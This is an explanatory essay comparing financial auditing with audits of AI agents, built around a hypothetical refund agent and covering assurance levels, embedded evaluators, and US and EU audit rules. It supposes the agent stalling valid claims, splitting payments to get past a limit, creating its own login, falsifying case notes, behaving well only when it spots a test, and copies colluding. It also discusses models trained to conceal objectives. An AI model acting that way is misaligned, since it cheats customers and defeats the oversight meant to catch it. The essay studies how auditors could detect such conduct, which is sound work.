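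The auditor then tests controls, such as a rule that staff approve every refund above $150, and compares a sample of refunds with the claims behind them. The auditor also asks the shop's bank to confirm the balance directly. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the shop's finances fairly in all material respects.

### Assertions and criteria

PCAOB groups management's assertions into five kinds, each with a rough counterpart for the agent.

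| Assertion | In the refunds account | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The shop paid every refund it recorded | Every logged action took place |
| Completeness | No refund is missing | The logs include every run |
| Valuation or allocation | The amounts are right | The shop graded each failure at the right severity |
| Rights and obligations | The shop really owes the refunds it lists as unpaid | The agent had permission for what it did |
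| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts classify refunds properly | The shop's report describes failures as failures |

None of the five assertions concerns the agent's objective. The standard lets auditors use other assertions if these cover the ways the accounts could be wrong. The shop could therefore add one, for example that the agent asks for a second photograph only when the first is unreadable.

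The criteria for judging such an assertion are weaker than accounting rules. An auditor can use the shop's refund policy, the agent's instructions and permissions, and consumer law to decide whether a $180 refund exceeded the limit, but not whether a dim photograph proves that a lamp is cracked. Accounting also requires judgement, for example in estimating how many customers will never pay what they owe, but accountants have shared rules and long experience of applying them.

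Accounting rules also come from outside the company, whereas the shop writes its own refund policy. If the shop added a line allowing the agent to ask for more proof whenever it sees fit, the agent could stall any claim and still comply. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to be able to define criteria themselves instead of only checking the company's choices. The shop's auditor should at least be able to report that a policy is so vague that the agent cannot violate it.

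### When a small amount matters

PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its test of materiality from the US Supreme Court. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. Other rule-makers word the test differently. According to Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue "Material"?*, under one US definition an error is material if it would probably influence a reasonable reader's judgement.

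US auditors have to express materiality for the accounts as a whole as a specific amount. This works because errors measured in money can be summed. If the agent overpaid 2,000 refunds by $60 each, the total error would be $120,000, which exceeds the $100,000 threshold even though each error is immaterial on its own. But if the agent instead stalled and refused ten valid $64 claims a week, customers would lose $33,280 a year (10 × 52 × 64), about a third of the threshold. An auditor of the accounts could correctly treat that as immaterial, but it might still matter to a customer deciding whether to buy from the shop.

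A dollar threshold would also miss an agent that creates a staff login for itself, because that action has no dollar amount. Because small amounts can matter, the standards require lower thresholds for sensitive items, such as dealings in which a manager has a conflict of interest. PCAOB also treats any fraud by senior managers as a sign of a material weakness in a company's controls, whatever the amount. However, AS 2105 says it is ordinarily not practical to design procedures to find errors that are material only for reasons other than their size.

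An audit of an agent can't rely on a monetary threshold alone, because some of the acts its readers fear most can't be measured in money. It needs two kinds of threshold. For frequent, limited harm, the threshold can be a rate. If the shop would withdraw the agent once more than 1% of its refusals were unjustified, the auditor could plan to detect a rate of 0.6%, for the same reason that the refunds account has a lower threshold than the accounts as a whole. For severe acts, such as creating a login or falsifying a case note to hide a refusal, the auditor and the shop can agree beforehand that a single instance crosses the threshold.

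### Who is the agent's bank?

A bank is a good source of evidence about a company's money because it keeps its own record of it. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) normally requires auditors to get evidence about cash and money owed by customers from a knowledgeable outside source, either by writing to it or by looking at its records directly. The auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies, so the company has less chance to alter them.

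Several outside parties can likewise confirm the refund agent's actions. The payment provider can confirm a refund, and the carrier can confirm a delivery date. But no outsider holds a record of why the agent asked for a second photograph. The vendor may store the model's inputs and written reasoning, but PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a confirming party has a reason to mislead them. The vendor has one because it sells the agent, and the lamp's owner has one because she wants her money back. Her most useful evidence would be the first photograph she sent, with the original email showing the date.

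The way the auditor asks also affects how reliable the evidence is. A customer who is asked "Did our agent ask for a second photograph because the first was too dark?" may simply agree. Having her write on a blank form what the agent requested, and when, gives more reliable evidence, but fewer people will fill it in. The weakest method is a negative confirmation, a letter requesting a reply only if something is wrong. It is not enough evidence by itself, because the auditor can't tell whether a customer who doesn't reply agrees or never opened the letter. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence that a shop's refusals were fair, since nobody asked those customers anything.

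Confirmation works about as well for the agent's payments as for the shop's cash. It can't show the agent's reasons, so the auditor needs paired tests and re-runs for those.

### Controls on one date and over a year

A control can fail because its design is wrong, so that it would not prevent the problem even if everyone followed it, or because people don't follow it. If the $150 limit applies to each payment and not to each claim, the agent can split a larger refund into smaller payments, so the design is faulty. If staff are supposed to approve larger refunds but click "OK" without looking, the design may be sound but the control doesn't operate.

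The PCAOB ranks the usual tests by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. Asking staff provides the least, followed by watching them work, inspecting documents and independently performing the control again, which provides the most. Performing the limit again means trying to pay $180 in a copy of the system. If one such payment went through, it would show that the limit can fail, but showing that the limit works takes more evidence.

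The shop's auditor can't test the vendor's controls in this way without the vendor's consent. Companies that provide services to many others often commission a SOC report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls. SOC 2 reports cover one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* explains that a Type 1 report covers the design and implementation of controls at one point in time, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over 6 to 18 months. For example, ANS Group's *ANS 2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025) covers the security controls of a managed IT service from August 2024 to July 2025.

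For the refund agent, a Type 1 report could establish that the vendor has a sensible procedure for approving changes to the model, but only a Type 2 report could show that the vendor followed it for the changes made that year. The PCAOB tells auditors that a report on design alone provides no evidence that controls worked.

Even a Type 2 report can go out of date. If it covers the year to July and the vendor replaces the model in September, the shop's auditor has to find out what changed. Some reports' conclusions also depend on the customer having controls of its own, such as keeping staff passwords out of the agent's reach, and the auditor has to check that the shop applies them. A clean report on security is almost no evidence of whether the agent decides claims fairly. The processing integrity category is more relevant to that question, but a vendor can choose to leave it out of the report.

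Two other principles carry over well. First, auditors can't infer from an absence of errors that a control works. A year without a serious alert doesn't show that the monitor works, so the auditor still has to measure its recall. Second, a weakness can be serious before it has caused any loss. If the agent can split payments, the auditor should report this even if the agent has never done so.

Financial controls usually constrain people from outside, through a second signature or a locked system. At the shop, however, the agent itself checks whether a claim meets the policy, so an auditor has to test the agent to test that control.

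### What auditors promise

An audit provides reasonable assurance, which is a high degree of confidence but not certainty. A review involves less work and provides limited assurance. Reviewers usually word their conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. Neither level of assurance is a percentage. A sample of refund runs may support a rate with 95% confidence, but that figure doesn't account for the chance that the reader misjudged a run or that the shop withheld logs.

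When a company restricts an audit of its internal control, the PCAOB requires the auditor to withdraw or state that they express no opinion, not just issue a more cautious one. An auditor who makes that statement must not list the procedures they carried out, because the list might overshadow it. Under the same rule, if the shop withheld three months of logs, its auditor would not write that they had read 5,000 other runs and found nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate reason.

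Even a properly performed financial audit can miss fraud. Under PCAOB's *AS 2401*, auditors seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether unintentional (error) or intentional (fraud). But staff may forge documents, which auditors are not trained to authenticate, or several people may agree on the same false explanation. Procedures that are good at finding errors may not detect fraud by someone who knows what the auditor will check.

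Regulators don't want auditors to use these limits as an excuse. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stresses that many standards besides AS 2401 require auditors to consider fraud. Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026) reports that the revised international standard, ISA 240, strengthens auditors' responsibilities for fraud throughout the audit.

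### Staff who know the audit and agents that recognise a test

AS 2401 lists three conditions that are generally present in fraud: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way to rationalise the act. At the shop, the ticket timer creates an incentive to request more proof, and there is an opportunity because nobody checks most of those requests. It is unclear whether an agent needs to rationalise anything, although its written reasoning sometimes contains what looks like an excuse.

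Intention is hard to establish for people as well. Financial auditors don't decide whether someone has committed fraud in the legal sense, and an auditor of the agent can likewise report a false case note without determining the agent's motive.

Auditors use surprise against staff who know the routine. PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* describes an element of unpredictability as a required response to the risk of fraud, and AS 2401 suggests counting cash or stock on unexpected dates. This works because a dishonest clerk can't prepare for a visit they don't expect. Random dates don't help against an agent that can recognise a planted claim from its contents. Suppose an agent would stall 5% of customers but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test. If it recognises none of 200 planted claims, the auditor should see about ten cases of stalling. If it recognises all but 20, the auditor should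 expect only one case and has a 36% chance of seeing none (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Collusion is also a bigger problem with AI agents. Companies have one person make payments and another approve them, so two people have to cooperate to commit fraud. If one copy of the refund agent approves another copy's payments, both may make the same mistake or follow the same tendency without communicating. The approver therefore has to be someone else, or at least a different model.

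In other ways the agent is easier to audit than a clerk, because the auditor can re-run its decisions and the agent may keep no memory of earlier tests. The next model could still learn the auditor's habits if someone published the tests and the vendor trained it on them.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues adapted assurance levels for companies that develop the most capable models. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) includes the access given at the level below and adds more.

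| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What could escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, its written reasoning, the ability to turn off safety filters, a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
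| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the system's internals, samples of training logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | The company's tests of the model give the same results when auditors repeat them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
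| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, checks of the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At higher assurance levels, the conclusions change in form as well as strength. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and report that they found no evidence of a problem, much as reviewers of accounts do. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors mainly use evidence they gathered themselves and make positive statements. They also check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed.

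In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. With enough investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. The refund shop could not justify even an AAL-1 audit, which might cost most of what the shop refunds in a year. If the agent's vendor commissioned one AAL-1 audit and split the cost evenly among its 600 shops, each would pay $500 to $1,000.

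The levels mainly measure how well auditors could detect deception by the company, but even an honest company can be unaware of its model's objective. AAL-2 includes a search for models that deliberately underperform in tests, and AAL-3 adds extensive study of model internals. In the AuditBench experiments, however, tools for examining internals were no better than ordinary chat on the models most strongly trained in concealment. An AAL-4 audit might therefore provide very high assurance that a company ran no secret training, but only modest assurance about the objective of the model it trained openly.

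### Internal audit at a developer

Internal auditors work for the company all year and report to its board, while external auditors only visit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose an internal audit team for AI developers. The team could consist entirely of employees, come from an outside firm, or combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the combination because it lets the company restrict its most sensitive information to a few people while still bringing in outsiders.

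Gomez and colleagues distinguish three subjects for these audits by how quickly the findings become outdated. Findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because models change and users discover new ways around their safeguards. Findings about the systems around a model, such as access controls and logging, last longer. Findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest and are the cheapest to obtain. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit of model behaviour would miss about two of every three releases.

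The paper proposes a design but doesn't test it, so it provides no evidence about how well such teams would work at AI developers. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by itself, but the two proposals are compatible. The PCAOB allows external auditors of internal control to use internal auditors' work to the extent that the internal auditors are competent and objective, and expects external auditors to do more of the work themselves where the risk is higher. An internal auditor could check every month that a developer's logs are complete, and an external auditor could repeat some of those checks and do all the tests for deception.

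### Auditing a system that changes every week

Continuous auditing is a better model for the refund agent than the annual audit of accounts. In finance, continuous auditing uses programs to test transactions as a company records them or soon afterwards, and auditors follow up on the exceptions. The PCAOB lists effective automation as one reason to test every item instead of a sample.

Each night at the shop, a program controlled by the auditor could match every refund with a claim and with the payment provider's list. It could also find split payments and count second requests for proof in the last week of the refund window. Each week, people would read a random sample of refusals to judge what a program can't. The auditor would repeat the paired tests whenever the agent changed.

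Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for AI developers, in which auditors assess governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents when they occur, and monitor fast-changing behaviour continuously. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change has to be before an earlier finding no longer holds. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions should not require a new audit, but adding a sentence about refund costs could change hundreds of decisions.

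Financial auditors can use a shortcut called benchmarking for automated controls. Once they have tested a fully automated control, they may rely on that test in later years if they verify that the program has not changed and that the company's controls over changes still work. The shop's auditor could use benchmarking for the $150 limit, which is ordinary software. It suits the agent much less well, because even an unchanged model doesn't always treat the same claim the same way. The agent's behaviour also depends on what customers send. PCAOB gives the example of a control built for positive amounts that fails on negative ones, and an agent tested on photographs could similarly go wrong when customers start sending videos.

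Continuous auditing can easily turn back into monitoring. If the shop can see the tests and relax a threshold whenever an alert is inconvenient, it is monitoring itself with the auditor's software. The auditor has to control the criteria, keep some tests secret and report to someone who can act on the results.

### How far the analogy holds

The best argument for the analogy is that financial auditors face the same practical problem as auditors of AI agents. They have too many transactions to read, they depend on records kept by the company they are examining, and someone may be trying to deceive them. They respond by stating criteria, testing controls directly, looking for outside evidence and refusing to give an opinion when they can't do enough work. These methods don't require them to know what anyone is thinking. They also don't depend on the subject being money, and SOC 2 reports already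 apply them to computer security.

Using the form of a financial audit can give an audit of AI agents more authority than it merits, because readers who see the words "reasonable assurance" may assume that the criteria are as settled as accounting rules. This risk is a reason to publish the criteria and state the level of assurance honestly, as the AALs are meant to do. Direct tests and outside confirmation are still worth keeping.

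The more serious objection is that accounts mostly describe the past, while people want to know what an agent will do next. No software update can change the fact that the shop paid $806,000 in refunds last year, but a sentence added to the agent's instructions tomorrow may change whether it tends to stall customers. A payment also leaves a trace with both payer and recipient, while an agent's reason for refusing a claim may leave none.

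Audits of internal control also deal with dispositions, which partly answers the objection to the analogy. Auditors assess whether there is a reasonable possibility that controls will fail to stop an error, even if none has occurred. But people designed those controls for a known purpose, and an auditor can usually work out from the design how they will behave in a new case, which nobody can yet do for a language model. The auditor's opinion on controls also applies as of a stated date and does not cover the following year.

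The shop's auditor could therefore give an opinion, like a financial auditor's, on whether the logs are complete, whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether the controls around it worked over a stated period. The auditor should report evidence about the agent's objective separately, as test results for one version of the agent and a stated range of claims. If a single clean opinion covered both, readers would probably trust the evidence about the objective as much as the findings on logs, permissions and controls, though it deserves less confidence.

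## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditor

An opinion on the refund agent is of little use to a customer if the auditor had a reason to be lenient. Accountants call freedom from such reasons independence, and their profession's international ethics code distinguishes two kinds. Independence in fact, or independence of mind in the code's terms, means that no outside influence compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider who knew all the circumstances would not suspect that it had been compromised.

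An auditor who owns shares in the agent's vendor may still report honestly, and would then be independent in fact but not in appearance. Another may appear independent while secretly hoping for a job at the vendor. Readers can't observe an auditor's state of mind, so independence rules mostly deal with visible ties, such as shareholdings, past jobs and who pays the auditor.

The refund shop is a poor choice to pay for the audit, though it is the obvious one. It saves money if the agent stalls customers, so it has little reason to pay someone to discover this. The vendor has even less reason, because it would lose sales if the audit found stalling. Customers would benefit most, but none of them would commission an audit over a $64 lamp.

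### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative to this arrangement, conducted with the regulator in 473 plants.

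About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not due only to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of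 the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced several changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Adopting only the central fund, for example, might not produce the same result. Pollution is also easier to check than an agent's behaviour, because a second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney. At the refund shop, a second reader could judge the same photographs, and a second tester could repeat the paired tests. But no instrument measures the agent's objective, so the auditor's conclusions about it can't be scored against a measurement.

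### Enron and the rating agencies

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk.

Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors has appointed the auditor of each listed US company and set the fee, though the company still pays it. Managers largely made these decisions before. The Act also bars auditors from selling their clients most other services and requires the partner in charge to change after five years. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, which until then had mainly reviewed one another.

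PCAOB inspections still find many deficient audits. In 2024, its staff found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the share was 20%, down from 26%. A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. These deficiencies are known only because the PCAOB reads the auditors' files.

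Credit rating agencies had similar incentives before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could try another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Government recognition of the agencies did not prevent these unreliable ratings.

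### Which rules reach an agent in use

Lawmakers have begun to require or encourage audits of AI, but few of the rules concern what agents do for customers.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What someone examines | Who does it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers | Whether the developer followed its own safety plan | An outside auditor that the developer hires | Every year from 2028 |
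| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law | Registered auditors only | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | AI risks, under criteria the state has yet to set | State-designated private organisations | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Controls during training and deployment | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company selects | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
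| FRONTIER Act | AI companies | Government safety criteria | Licensed private organisations | Still a bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance and compliance in use | The provider itself | In practice, 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The provider, which reports to an authority | As for Article 72 |

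Illinois is the first US state to require an outside audit of AI companies' safety claims. The audit compares what a developer did with what it promised in its plan, so it covers deployed agents only to the extent that the plan does, and a developer that promised little could pass. The auditor must be competent, follow generally accepted auditing standards and share no financial interest with the developer. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski object that the law provides no licence, registry or disciplinary board for such auditors. They founded an AI assurance company and would gain from a new profession, but they identify a real problem. Accounting firms can hire people who understand the most advanced models, but they still have to build that expertise into an audit method that meets professional standards. Many specialist laboratories have research relationships with the developers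 they would audit.

California regulates auditors but doesn't require companies to have an audit. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, auditors under AB 1405 may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Nobody may work on an audit if they were responsible for its subject within the past 12 months. The auditor registry is to open in 2027, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations". In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit under this law is relevant but doesn't decide the case.

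These laws might cover an auditor of the refund agent if state consumer law required the shop to have controls on refunds. An audit of the agent could then count as an audit of those controls, and the auditor would have to register. Searching for an objective that breaks no law would probably fall outside the definition.

Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026, brought some deadlines forward. It gave state officials and national experts until 16 November to recommend whether IVOs should work inside AI companies and verify their risk assessments, and whether companies should have to report loss-of-control incidents. It also raised the idea of a government-verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models. Placing an IVO inside a company could bring an auditor much closer to agents at work than either law does, but the order asked only for recommendations.

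The commitments in the White House accord go further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. An internal team should check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work, and a committee of independent directors should oversee both. The National Law Review points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require their reports to be published. A company could therefore choose its own auditor and tell the public only that it had passed.

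Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would make IVOs part of federal law. CNBC reports that the policy non-profit Fathom helped draft the bill.

The EU provisions deal most directly with systems in use. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how they perform throughout their lifetime, including data from the companies that use them. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But Article 72 describes monitoring by the provider, not an audit, and Article 73 applies only after a serious incident. Neither article would cover the refund agent, because it is not on the Act's high-risk list.

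### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, from two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said the sources' account did not describe all its discussions, but that it did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

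Ten days later, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise and own no equity in the company they assess. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators start on a lower tier, where they do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

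OpenAI named four evaluators in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their assessments as pilots, with rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public |
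| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with agreed resources | Redaction of confidential information |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI approves staff contacts and may withhold sensitive material | Redactions, and special rules for what staff say |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
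| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Plans to publish findings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Some of these arrangements resemble an audit much more than others. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months on four questions, including whether models have attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Goodfire will instead help OpenAI debug its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire's findings may be useful, but its work has no stated criteria, and its main reader is OpenAI, the company under examination.

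None of the evaluators has clear access to what agents do for customers. Because Anthropic excludes customer data, METR could not read the refund shop's runs even if the agent were built on Claude, though it can study agents that Anthropic's own staff use. OpenAI's first assessments likewise concentrate on training and internal use. Privacy is a good reason to protect customers' data, but customers could agree to share it, or evaluators could search anonymised runs without taking copies.

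METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report from inside Anthropic, studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one, so METR's independence matters more.

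Apollo's terms create a similar problem with information from staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but can't repeat the claim.

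Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends for the six-week pilot, which starts in early December. But Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also send an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the closest equivalent in these pilots to the audit committees created after Enron.

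Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's work at OpenAI will be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can request further conversations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

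In some of these arrangements, evaluators' reliance on the developer for access is a bigger problem than payment. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace, and METR took none for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is another of Anthropic's evaluators, though it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. But an unpaid evaluator can still lose access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators telling her that "we have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The pilots let the developer choose its evaluator, whereas in the Gujarat experiment the plant neither chose nor paid its auditor.

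### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation.

The researchers say the stated reasons were a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying he was told on his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion.

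OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company referred to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also agreed with the letter's recommendations on monitoring and outside assessment. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not make clear whether it had told the researchers what the additional breach was.

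Outsiders can't decide between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Both could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone else. Either way, an auditor has to worry about the effect on remaining staff. Balesni reports that former colleagues are afraid to speak and fear searches of their personal phones. A company could reduce that fear without giving up its secrets by writing down what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and letting them talk in private. METR proposed private interviews in October, and more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for protection against retaliation.

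### The case for licensed private auditors

Fathom and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, want governments to license private organisations, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to do the testing. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a similar proposal in 2023. In both, the government decides what outcomes are acceptable, and private bodies work out how to measure them. Companies choose among the licensed bodies, which therefore compete to find better and cheaper methods. A body can lose its licence if it approves companies that fail to meet the government's standards.

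The argument for this division is that elected governments should decide how much risk people have to bear, but are slow to hire specialists and rewrite technical rules. A rule written in 2024 for testing agents would already be out of date. Freedman also sees the licence as protection against the pressures on today's evaluators, who may start to approve anything if their income depends on a few large laboratories. In Fathom's version, companies take part voluntarily and get partial protection from liability in return.

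Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition among auditors would push standards down. His main example is the credit rating agencies, which had official recognition but lost business whenever they were stricter than a rival. Punishment comes late and is often small. He cites a $745,000 fine for the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Arthur Andersen did lose its clients after Enron, but Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few are left.

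A large fine may not deter an auditor from concealing a problem if concealment is rarely discovered. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an auditor makes $40,000 a year from the refund agent's vendor and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If reporting that the agent stalls customers carries a 50% chance of losing the contract, the expected cost of reporting is $100,000. Concealment could bring a $500,000 fine, but if only one case in 20 is discovered, the expected fine is $25,000. The auditor is financially better off keeping quiet as long as the chance of discovery is below 20%.

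Scholl adds that buyers of AI, unlike buyers of a building, may not demand strict audits, because much of the harm could fall on others. The refund shop, for example, might well prefer a lenient auditor, since its customers are the ones harmed if its agent stalls.

His argument is strongest against a system in which companies choose their auditor and nobody repeats the auditor's work, and weaker against licensing itself. A government could check licensed auditors often enough that concealing problems wouldn't be worth the risk, though neither California law nor the federal bill yet shows that one will. Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose real penalties on developers, a feature that Scholl notes is missing from Fathom's proposal. That would give the auditors more power over their clients, but a regulator that punished harshly could still lose customers to a more lenient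 one.

### Taking the choice away from the client

Random assignment removes the auditor's fear of losing a particular client. In the example above, an adverse report would cost the auditor nothing, and even a one-in-20 chance of a fine would make honesty the better choice. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law required only a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the system.

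Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. That is a fair objection to adding random assignment to Fathom's plan without changing anything else. But auditors could compete on accuracy instead of competing for clients, as in the second year in Gujarat, and those whose findings hold up when someone else repeats the work could get more assignments. This would work for common failures such as unjustified refusals, but not for a catastrophe that may never happen, because careless and careful auditors would have the same record until it happened.

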